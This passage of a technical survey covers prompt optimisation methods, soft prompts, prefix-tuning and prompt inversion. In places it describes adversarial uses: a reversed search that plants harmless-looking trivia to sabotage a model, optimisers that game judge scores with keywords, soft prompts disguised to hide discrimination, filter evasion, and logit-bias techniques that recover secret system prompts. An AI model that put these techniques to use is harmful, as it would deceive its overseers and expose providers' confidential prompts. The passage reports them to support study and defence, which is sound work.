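The revising model receives the messages, the answers and the scorer's comments, such as "Expected replacement: the customer rejects a refund." It infers that the parent prompt produces the label "refund" whenever a customer mentions money, and adds two sentences: "Choose the label for what the customer wants the shop to do now. A customer who rejects a refund, or would want one only later, is not asking for one." The batch score rises from one out of three to three out of three, and the revised prompt enters the pool.

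This is weak evidence, because the model wrote the revision to fix these messages. The validation set is a better test. On its 50 messages, the revision might fix six mistakes and introduce two new ones.

Real revisions can be much longer. Agrawal and colleagues started with a one-line instruction to write a query for the second search in a question-answering system. The evolved prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. It also gives an example about the population of Madeira, which the model seems to have taken from a training question.

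GEPA can also merge two members of the pool. If the search prompt has improved in one line of descent and the answering prompt in another, a merge combines the two improved prompts. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4%, but lowered the average of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 54.9% to 52.4%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, since they used the same settings for both models and merging helps only after the lines have become different enough.

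### GEPA against GRPO and MIPROv2

The most striking result in the *GEPA* paper is a comparison with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to each question and adjusts the weights towards the better ones. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
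| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| Using an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Most of GEPA's runs only scored candidate prompts on validation examples. The revising model needed just 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best prompt, plausibly because a written record of a failed run contains far more information than a single number.

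The margin over GRPO probably overstates the advantage of prompts over training. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs, while a better prompt alone could add 20 points, which suggests that GRPO worked badly on that task. GRPO also scored clearly higher on AIME, where there is less to explain in a prompt and the model mostly needs to be better at maths. GRPO updated only a small set of added weights in these runs, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it updated all of them.

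GEPA also beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models. On GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average score from 53.0% to 58.7%, while GEPA raised it to 65.2%. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter because they contained instructions instead of long solved examples. Its lead over other methods is less clear. Wang and colleagues gave several methods 5,000 evaluation calls each on IFBench and two tasks from outside the *GEPA* paper. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, GEPA gained 5.2 points on average and ProTeGi gained 4.3. With Gemma 3 27B, GEPA gained 3.9 and ProTeGi gained 4.0.

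Wang and colleagues' own method, APEX, gained 11.2 and 6.8 points. It concentrates on examples that recent prompts sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because examples that every prompt gets right or every prompt gets wrong don't help to choose between prompts. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, reduced the amount of scoring in a different way, by building a pool of 100 prompts using only small batches and then running 20 of them on the full validation set. One of their two variants came first in seven of ten combinations of model and task, compared with a GEPA set-up that used 30 full validations. Choosing the 20 at random worked about as well as using a trained predictor.

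### Models trained to write instructions

All these methods use the same prompt for every input. Another approach trains a guide model to write a new instruction for each input, which a second model then follows. Training changes the guide's weights, but the second model can be one that is accessible only through a text interface.

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, to write plans for older Claude Haiku models. In the first stage, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan for each training problem and Haiku tried to follow it. If Haiku failed, Sonnet revised the plan. The researchers kept the plans that worked and fine-tuned the guide to imitate them. The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward

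$$\tilde{R} = I\,\Big(R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa\,\max(0,\,-\Delta R)\Big)$$

$I$ is 1 if the plan has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the score of Haiku's answer. $\beta$ is a small bonus for correct format. $J$ is a rating of the plan by a judge model, which also checks that the plan doesn't give away the final answer. $\Delta R$ is the change in Haiku's score compared with working alone, so the last term penalises plans that lower the score. With invented settings of $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 1$, and a plan rated 0.5, the reward is 1.2 if Haiku succeeds. If Haiku fails a problem it would have solved alone, the reward is −0.8.

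Lingam and colleagues argue that a guide is only as good as the second model's ability to follow it. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that this model carries out a plan successfully. For a task with one answer, scored from 0 to 1, they prove that the guided system falls short of a strong teacher by at most

$$2\,(1 - \alpha)$$

If plans work 90% of the time, the shortfall is at most 0.2, but the bound is uninformative once $\alpha$ drops to one half. The proof assumes that the model matches the teacher whenever it carries out a plan successfully.

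| System | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Haiku alone | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Haiku with an untrained guide | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Haiku with a guide after the first stage | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| Haiku with a guide after both stages | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9% | 84.2% |

The maths tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and the programming tests used Claude 3 Haiku. Two models that each solve under three-quarters of the problems solve more than 90% together. Some of that skill came from Sonnet 4.5, because the guide was trained to imitate its plans. The guide was also trained on GSM8K's training problems, though not on HumanEval's. Current models have much less room to improve on either test, and Lingam and colleagues did not try multi-step tasks that use tools.

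### How large the gains were in 2026

In their main experiment, Zhou and Cheng kept a GEPA-like search fixed and varied what the revising model could read. Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off, answered the questions and wrote the revisions. The table shows test accuracy for four of the nine strategies.

| What the revising model read | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench |
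|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting prompt) | 34.0% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Only failures | 67.7% | 70.2% | 62.2% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Failures and successes, balanced | 62.2% | 68.9% | 62.7% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| No examples | 46.3% | 68.2% | 63.3% | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| Examples for every second revision | 46.6% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 45.3% | 34.5% |

Reading only failures nearly doubled accuracy on LiveBench-Math, where the starting prompt was just "Answer the given math question." On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered accuracy by 3 points. The other strategies that changed the prompt also lowered accuracy on GPQA, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, even though their prompts had all gained at least 4 points on the validation questions.

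Small differences in this table mean little. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, and a strategy that left the GPQA prompt unchanged scored 1.1 points above the starting prompt by chance. The fourth row is still surprising, because a model that saw no examples wrote useful revisions, provided that the program tested them on examples before accepting them. Without that test, the average gain over the five datasets was 1.4 points instead of 4.5.

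Yang and Li (*Compile as Hypothesis*, 2026) are more pessimistic. They tested four kinds of optimiser on strong reasoning models and report that structured search, which chooses among fixed components of a prompt, brought no significant gain. GEPA made no difference to Qwen3.8-flash on a financial task either. Many of these comparisons used only 20 test examples and 8 validation examples, which is too few to exclude a modest improvement. Their test on 190 GPQA questions is more convincing. Five versions of the prompt scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA found nothing worth accepting in 28 attempts.

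Yet in the same paper, GEPA raised GPT-6's score on the financial task from 0.704 to 0.844, a large gain on one of the strongest models tested. Part of the new prompt copied the scoring rules, which the revising model had worked out from feedback on failures. When Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.809, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. The paper elsewhere gives the full prompt's score as 0.891, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's main finding therefore applies to structured search and is weaker evidence about methods that can rewrite the prompt freely.

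Lesort and colleagues used a better sample size, with 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the final score. They ran six optimisers on eight models, using Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the proposed prompts. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser, though the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score, and one that added solved puzzles to the prompt lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%.

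The chess study also tested whether a prompt optimised for one model helps others. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak model that only chooses among legal moves, raised accuracy for all seven other models. Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt lowered accuracy for five of the other seven. Flash Lite's best prompts consisted mostly of solved examples, which may be more specific to one model than general advice is. Transfer worked better in earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, where GEPA prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

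A prompt optimised for one task can also fail to help with a closely related one. Prompts optimised for chess puzzles did not significantly improve the average quality of models' moves when the models played against a chess engine from ordinary opening positions.

### Room for improvement and noisy scores

Yang and Li distinguish three reasons a model may score low: it lacks the knowledge, it runs out of tokens, or it misunderstands the format or the instructions. A better prompt fixes the third problem but can do little about the other two. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, all six versions of the prompt scored at the bottom of the scale. On AIME, the model already solved all 60 problems, so a better prompt could not raise the score. These distinctions also help to explain why an optimiser looks good when it starts from a crude prompt, and why a developer should compare its result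 with a careful handwritten prompt.

Even where better prompts exist, the search has to recognise them. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, analysed how hard this is. Suppose a program tries $N$ prompts on one question, $M$ times each, and prompt $n$ succeeds with probability $p_n$. The expected variance among the measured scores is the sum of a part due to chance and a part due to real differences between the prompts:

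$$V_{\text{chance}} = \frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n), \qquad V_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_n$. For two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, $V_{\text{chance}}$ is $0.1225/M$ and $V_{\text{real}}$ is 0.0025. Chance contributes as much as the real difference until $M$ exceeds 49. Even with 49 runs each, the worse prompt would come out ahead about 16% of the time if a coin flip settled ties. With 8 runs each, it would do so about 35% of the time.

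Testing prompts on more questions reduces the effect of chance, but it can also shrink the real differences between their average scores. If one prompt is better on half the questions and another is better by the same amount on the rest, their averages are equal and more testing won't separate them. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in AIME, where different prompts worked best on different problems, while in IFBench a good prompt tended to help across all the questions. Accordingly, GEPA raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 35.0% to 39.1% on IFBench but left it at about 47% on AIME.

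The p1 method trains a model to write system prompts using only the questions on which results differ most between prompts. Training on two problems from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%. Two problems don't always work this well. Another pair gave 50.1%, a smaller model gained only 1.4 points, and on IFBench training on all 64 questions worked best. A developer also needs many more than two questions to find out which pair works well.

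Searching among many prompts also inflates the winner's validation score, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck. If 20 prompts each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the best of them would typically score about 69% on 24 validation questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) warns that its own winner's validation score is inflated in this way, since the search chose among candidates using 24 tasks and a judge whose scores varied. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 points on the test.

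Overfitting is sometimes visible in the prompt. In the *p1* study, GEPA's prompt for AIME included a passage about line segments of unit length between the two axes, which fits a particular training problem and almost nothing else. General rules about wording are harder to find. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested 60 associations between types of edit and accuracy across 2,095 revisions. Only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both in tasks that require following a sequence of steps. In those tasks, adding redundant material was associated with lower accuracy, and asking the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with higher accuracy.

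The model behind an interface can also change during a search. Yang and Li found that one unchanged prompt scored about 87% on GPQA and then 65% two days later, which they attribute to a change by the provider. During outages, a service that resold access to GPT-6 also sent some of their requests to a different model without notice. Such changes could easily look like the effect of revising a prompt, so they compared only prompts tested on the same day and checked which model had answered.

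### Flawed scores and readable prompts

A search can also exploit errors in the score, much as best-of-N can return worthless answers that a reward model overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser whose judge gave high marks to explanations containing certain keywords. The revised prompt made every explanation begin with a stock introduction full of those keywords, which raised the score but added nothing useful. The judge's own prompt had been tuned on 15 cases, where its ratings agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

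How often this happens depends on the optimiser. In *PrefPO* (2026), a judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the criteria, compared with 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so some of the flags are false alarms.

Optimizing a prompt for a score can break requirements the score doesn't measure, even when the optimizer isn't gaming the score. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA and scored only whether the answer was right. Correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share of responses with valid citations fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. This happened because the new prompts made the model reason before writing the required JSON, and a 200-token limit cut off many responses before any answer appeared. With a limit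 of 1,024 tokens, those failures disappeared and accuracy rose further.

An average score can also hide answers that a revision broke. On a set of legal questions, one of Mitra and Mahmud's revisions fixed 8 answers and broke 9, so 17 answers changed but the number correct fell by only one. Listing the answers that a revision fixed and broke requires no extra scoring, because the program has already scored them.

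Ordinary language makes some of these problems easier to find. Anyone can read a prompt and notice copied scoring rules or a passage that fits only one training question, which isn't possible with a change to billions of weights. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the effect of a small change in the text may be hard to predict. In an extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. One prompt inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the ordinary instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. A reviewer would have noticed the trivia but would probably have thought it harmless. Deleting passages one at a time and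 rerunning the examples, as xAI did with Grok's prompt, is a more reliable way to find out what each passage does than reading the prompt.

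## Prompts found with gradients, and prompts recovered from outputs

When a language model rewrites a prompt, each change has to be tested to see whether it helps. Anyone with access to the weights of the model being prompted can instead use gradients to estimate which changes should help. But gradients describe the effect of small changes to numbers, and there is no word a hundredth of the way from "refund" to "replacement". Soft prompts avoid this problem by replacing words with vectors that can take any value.

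### Training a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put *k* extra vectors in front of those for the input's tokens and trained only the extra ones. The procedure, called prompt tuning, works like this:

1. Choose *k* starting vectors, such as those of common words or of the task's labels.
2. Put them in front of the vectors of a training example and run the frozen model.
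3. Compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer.
4. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in the *k* vectors affects the loss, and adjust those numbers slightly to reduce it.
5. Repeat with other examples.

In one formula, the program looks for the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P(y \mid v_1, \dots, v_k, x)$$

If the right label is "replacement" and the online shop's model gives it a probability of 0.4, the loss for the message is 0.92. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

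Soft prompts take up little space. The largest model that Lester and colleagues used, Google's T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A soft prompt of five vectors therefore has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers. A company with a thousand tasks could store one copy of the model and a thousand small files, instead of a thousand copies of the model.

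Lester and colleagues tested prompts of 100 vectors on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Small T5 models did clearly worse with prompt tuning than with full fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and had closed at 11 billion weights. The largest model also did well with a single trained vector and with random starting values, whereas most of the smaller models needed longer prompts and better starting values.

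Whether a soft prompt works depends partly on how the frozen model was trained. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in damaged text, with a special token marking each gap. Tuning a soft prompt never got several mid-sized versions to produce a permitted label, and they scored zero on many tasks. Lester and colleagues fixed this by first training the models further on ordinary text continuation, a single change to the weights that served all tasks.

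### A prefix at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) had placed trained vectors deeper in the model. At each layer, a model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. It compares each later token with the keys to determine how much attention to give each earlier token, then combines the values in those proportions. Prefix-tuning adds a few imaginary tokens at the start and directly trains their keys and values at every layer.

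Li and Liang tried this on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, 24 layers, and keys and values of 1,024 numbers each. Five imaginary tokens need 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers, which matches the roughly 250,000 they report for turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written text from 0 to 100, prefix-tuning scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. Training ten vectors at the input only, as prompt tuning does, scored 62.2, and training twenty did no better.

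That gap is consistent with the results of Lester and colleagues, because GPT-2 Medium is about thirty times smaller than T5-XXL, and input vectors alone were also weak on small T5 models. Prefix-tuning had limits on harder tasks too. When Li and Liang used it to summarise news articles with another model, BART, it scored somewhat below fine-tuning, even though the share of parameters they trained was twenty times as large as in the restaurant task.

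Freezing the weights seems to help most when the test material differs from the training material. On tables about subjects absent from training, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium scored 27.7 and the prefix-tuned version 45.6, though the gap was smaller with GPT-2 Large, at 43.1 against 47.7. Lester and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on other sources. Prompt tuning beat fine-tuning by 12.5 points on textbook questions but lost by 1 to 2 points on two other sets. A plausible reason for the gains is that a few vectors have too little freedom to memorise quirks of the training data, as full fine-tuning can.

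### Searching without gradients

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, asked whether a customer could find a soft prompt without seeing the weights. Without gradients, a program has to try out values and compare the scores. Their prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and blind search among 51,200 numbers is hopeless. They therefore searched for only 500 numbers, $z$, and expanded these into a full prompt:

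$$p = p_0 + A z$$

Here $p_0$ is a starting prompt and $A$ is a random matrix that the program draws once and never changes. Earlier work suggested that a random 500-dimensional slice could contain a good prompt. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found that adjusting a few hundred numbers in this way could achieve 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on the same model, RoBERTa.

The search uses the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES. It draws 20 candidates for $z$ from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the resulting prompts on the training examples, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates. A budget of 8,000 requests allows 400 rounds. The results below are in per cent, with 16 training examples per label. The pretrained start is a value of $p_0$ that was trained beforehand on a large public set of sentence pairs and used only for the three tasks that compare two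 sentences.

| Method | Film reviews | Encyclopedia topics (14 labels) | Entailment | Average of 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 79.8 | 41.3 | 31.1 | 62.6 |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 68.2 | 87.8 | 36.1 | 63.5 |
| The same, pretrained start | – | – | 64.6 | 74.4 |
| Black-box tuning | 89.6 | 87.8 | 46.6 | 73.0 |
| The same, pretrained start | – | – | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.4 | 98.0 | 54.6 | 78.9 |

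In Sun and colleagues' experiments, black-box tuning, which searches for a prompt without using gradients, did better than gradient-based training of the same kind of prompt. They suspect that gradient-based training overfits such a small training set. Their claim that black-box tuning also beats full fine-tuning is weaker, because it depends on starting from a prompt pretrained on extra data. Without that data, black-box tuning scored almost 6 points lower than fine-tuning on average.

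Black-box tuning also requires more access than its name suggests. The customer doesn't need the model's weights, but the interface must accept vectors as input and return logits, which the leading commercial ones don't do. The method would therefore suit a provider that wanted to offer soft prompts without releasing its model, but customers can't use it unless the provider supports it.

### Trained caches for long documents

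A newer use of prefix-tuning is to replace long documents. A model caches the keys and values of the text it has processed so that it needn't recompute them for each new token, and the cache grows in proportion to the text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

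A cartridge is a small cache trained in advance to stand in for one document. The obvious way to train it is to have it predict the document's own text. With this method, the model could recite the document using a cache 107 times smaller, but it answered other kinds of questions about the document badly.

Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced this with a method they call self-study. The program gives the model a chunk of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and has it write a question and an answer about that chunk. It then trains the cartridge $Z$ so that the model without the chunk makes the same predictions as the model with it. For each question and answer $x$, training reduces

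$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\cdot \mid \text{chunk}, x_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, P_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The cartridge is thus learning from how the model would *use* the document, rather than from its wording.

On average across the tests, cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and one machine could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving was about tenfold for medical records and a hundredfold for questions about research papers. Because the program works through the document in chunks, the document can be longer than the model could read at once. A cartridge trained on a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, let a model limited to 128,000 tokens translate much better than it did with the beginning of the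 book in its prompt.

The cache's starting values made a large difference to accuracy on the medical records. Random numbers gave 29.9%, the keys and values of random words gave 51.3%, and those of the document's opening gave 55.3%.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared cartridges with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to a model's weights. As they enlarged the LoRA version, the model's accuracy on unrelated exam questions fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, but with a cartridge it fell only to 54.3%. The cartridge apparently gives the model a document to consult without affecting much else.

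Training one of these caches took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, even for a model with 8 billion weights, while reading a document is far quicker. The training is worthwhile for a contract or a medical history that people ask about hundreds of times, but makes little sense for a web page that somebody reads once or a file that changes every day. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the approach to large collections of documents, with caches 10 to 100 times smaller than the originals.

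Plain soft prompts are still used, including for models that process images. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares them with LoRA on tasks such as detecting objects and controlling robots. One of its robot prompts has eight vectors, while the LoRA version that covers the same part of the model trains 19.6 million parameters. The soft prompt mainly saves storage, because training it still requires backpropagating through every frozen layer. To run a finished soft prompt with standard software, the researchers add its vectors to the model's vocabulary as if they were new words.

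### Finding tokens that anyone can type

A soft prompt works only with the model that produced it, because another model's vectors have different meanings and may have a different length. A hard prompt can be used with other models and entered through a text interface. Gradients can help find hard prompts, as two methods show.

Shin and colleagues' *AutoPrompt* (2020) uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps. The program adds several placeholder tokens to the prompt and improves them one at a time. For the token in one position, it computes the gradient $g$ of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that token's vector. It then estimates how good each word $w$ in the vocabulary would be in that position from the product

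$$w \cdot g$$

where $w$ also stands for the word's vector. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the gradient were (2, −1). A word at (0.5, −1) would score 2, one at (1, 0.5) would score 1.5, and one at (−1, 1) would score −3. One backward pass thus ranks the entire vocabulary.

The ranking is only a rough guide, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a word is a large one. The program therefore runs the model with each of the top candidates in place, takes the one with the lowest loss, and keeps it only if it improves on the current prompt. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) uses the method and describes these steps. Running the model on the candidates takes most of the computation.

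PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids testing candidates. It keeps a soft prompt in the background and repeats three steps:

1. Replace each vector with that of the nearest real token.
2. Run the model on these real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the background vectors, not to the real tokens.

After the last iteration, the real tokens nearest to the background vectors become the prompt. The background vectors accumulate small steps that rounding would erase. Suppose a vocabulary has one token at 0 and another at 1, and the gradients push the vector up by 0.2 each time. A program that rounded to the nearest token after every step would return to 0 each time. PEZ's background vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

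Wen and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to find prompts for classifying film reviews, then tried the same prompts on other models. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The first row shows results with only a fixed template around the review.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT 2.7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 72.5 | 58.7 |
| Simplified AutoPrompt | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.0 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
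| PEZ | 88.1 | 79.7 | 63.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | – | – | – | – |

The hard prompts transferred in the sense that they helped other models, and PEZ's raised OPT 6.7B's accuracy by almost 14 points. But even with these prompts, every other model was less accurate than the much smaller GPT-2 Large. The soft prompt was about 5 points better on the model it was trained on, so restricting the search to real tokens lowered accuracy by roughly that much. The comparison with AutoPrompt is also limited, because Wen and colleagues saved computation by using a version that takes gradient steps and rounds to real tokens without testing a shortlist of candidates. The full method might have done better.

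These prompts consist of tokens but rarely read like instructions. Most were incoherent, though some contained sensible hints, such as "BBC" in a prompt for sorting news. Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find prompts that describe pictures for an image generator, and these mixed gibberish and emojis with useful words such as "campfire". Attackers can also use a search that optimizes only a score, for example to find prompts that get past a filter for banned words.

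For an ordinary task today, having a language model rewrite the instructions is usually more practical than searching for a prompt with gradients. Gradient search is more useful for finding an input that produces a given output, even if that input looks odd.

### Why the nearest words explain little

Lester and colleagues tried to interpret soft prompts by listing the real words closest to each vector. The neighbours of a single vector were often related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". A prompt trained on yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them scientific, had many neighbours like "science" and "technology". But the words didn't form an instruction when read in order.

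Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly such a reading can mislead. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with an added penalty for moving away from a text that had nothing to do with the task:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \gamma \cdot \text{distance to the chosen text}$$

They used 62 such texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. With a small penalty ($\gamma = 0.01$), the nearest words reproduced the chosen text almost exactly, while the prompt still worked for its intended task. On film reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the overlap with the chosen text was 98%. For one prompt that rated films on a five-point scale, the nearest words exactly matched a line of computer code for keeping a number within limits. That prompt scored 50.5%, compared with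 an average of 50.3% for prompts without the penalty.

They also tried texts that correctly described the task. Accuracy fell about as much as with irrelevant texts, by around 1.5% on average.

This happens because every real token is the nearest token to infinitely many vectors around it, and the layers above can respond very differently to those vectors. Consistent with this, the performance lost by disguising a prompt fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest. The same facts explain why rounding a finished soft prompt to real words usually ruins it, and why PEZ computes its gradients at real tokens throughout.

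Khashabi and colleagues' experiment shows that a soft prompt's neighbours can't serve as a safety check. It doesn't show that the neighbours of an ordinary soft prompt are meaningless, because the researchers trained their prompts to be misleading. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers a harmless reading of it, but the prompt discriminates against a minority. Testing the prompt on varied applications would be a much better check than reading it.

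A better translator might recover more of a soft prompt's meaning. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a soft prompt's vectors as input and write an equivalent prompt in words. The model translates all the vectors together instead of one at a time. Someone who wants to hide a soft prompt's purpose could presumably train the prompt against this translator too.

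### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

Prompt inversion is the attempt to recover the text of an existing prompt when only its effects are visible. The target might be a company's system prompt or another user's message.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that a model's next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the text before that token. The prompt affects the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including tens of thousands that the model will almost certainly not choose. The researchers trained a second model, an inverter, to predict prompts from these probabilities. It recovered 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly.

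Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, extended this to many tokens of output. Their method, PILS, relies on a shortcut. A model computes the logit of token *i* as $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is its last internal vector, with $D$ numbers, and $w_i$ is a fixed vector for that token. Since logprobs differ by the same amounts as logits,

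$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h$$

Each difference gives one linear equation for the $D$ unknown numbers in $h$, so about $D + 1$ logprobs contain the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is roughly 4,600 values per step instead of 100,277. An outsider doesn't know the vectors $w_i$ of a closed model, so these values give only an unknown linear transformation of $h$. The transformation is always the same, so the inverter can learn to work with it.

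A program can recover all these logprobs from an interface that returns only the top token's logprob, if users can add a bias to any logit. For each other token, the program finds the smallest bias that makes it the top token, then subtracts that bias from the original top token's logprob. In the four-token example at the start, A has a logprob of −0.50 and D needs a bias of 3 to become the top token, so D's logprob is −3.50.

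The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. All the inverters were trained on prompts like those in the third column. Output2prompt, which needs only the model's text output, comes from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024).

| Method | What it uses | General instructions | Programming requests | Conversational requests |
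|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to repeat its prompt | Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Morris and colleagues, tuned for this model | Probabilities, one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Output2prompt | Text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS | Probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

More steps of output help because a model often repeats or paraphrases its prompt, and may not reach a particular part of it until late in the answer. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of the programming requests when given 16 steps of output and 56.7% when given 32.

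Asking the model directly for its prompt failed completely on the chat model. On the base version of Llama 2, the best wording of the question recovered 61.5% of programming requests and 64.5% of conversational ones, beating PILS on both. Base models readily repeat their context, but chat training discourages this. Llama 3 Instruct, a newer chat model, was also harder to invert. PILS recovered 32.6% of general instructions and 5.1% of conversational requests from it.

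### What inversion means for secret prompts

System prompts, which companies have most reason to protect, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues scored the word overlap between the real and recovered prompts from 0 to 100. PILS scored 38.3 on a collection of role descriptions and 34.1 on prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. At that level, an attacker would often learn what the prompt is about, but not its exact rules.

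Providers can defend against PILS simply by removing the logit bias setting, which Nazir and colleagues point out blocks their way of collecting logprobs. Many of the newest closed models no longer return logprobs at all, so in late 2026 the strongest form of inversion applies mainly to older models and to services that still expose these settings.

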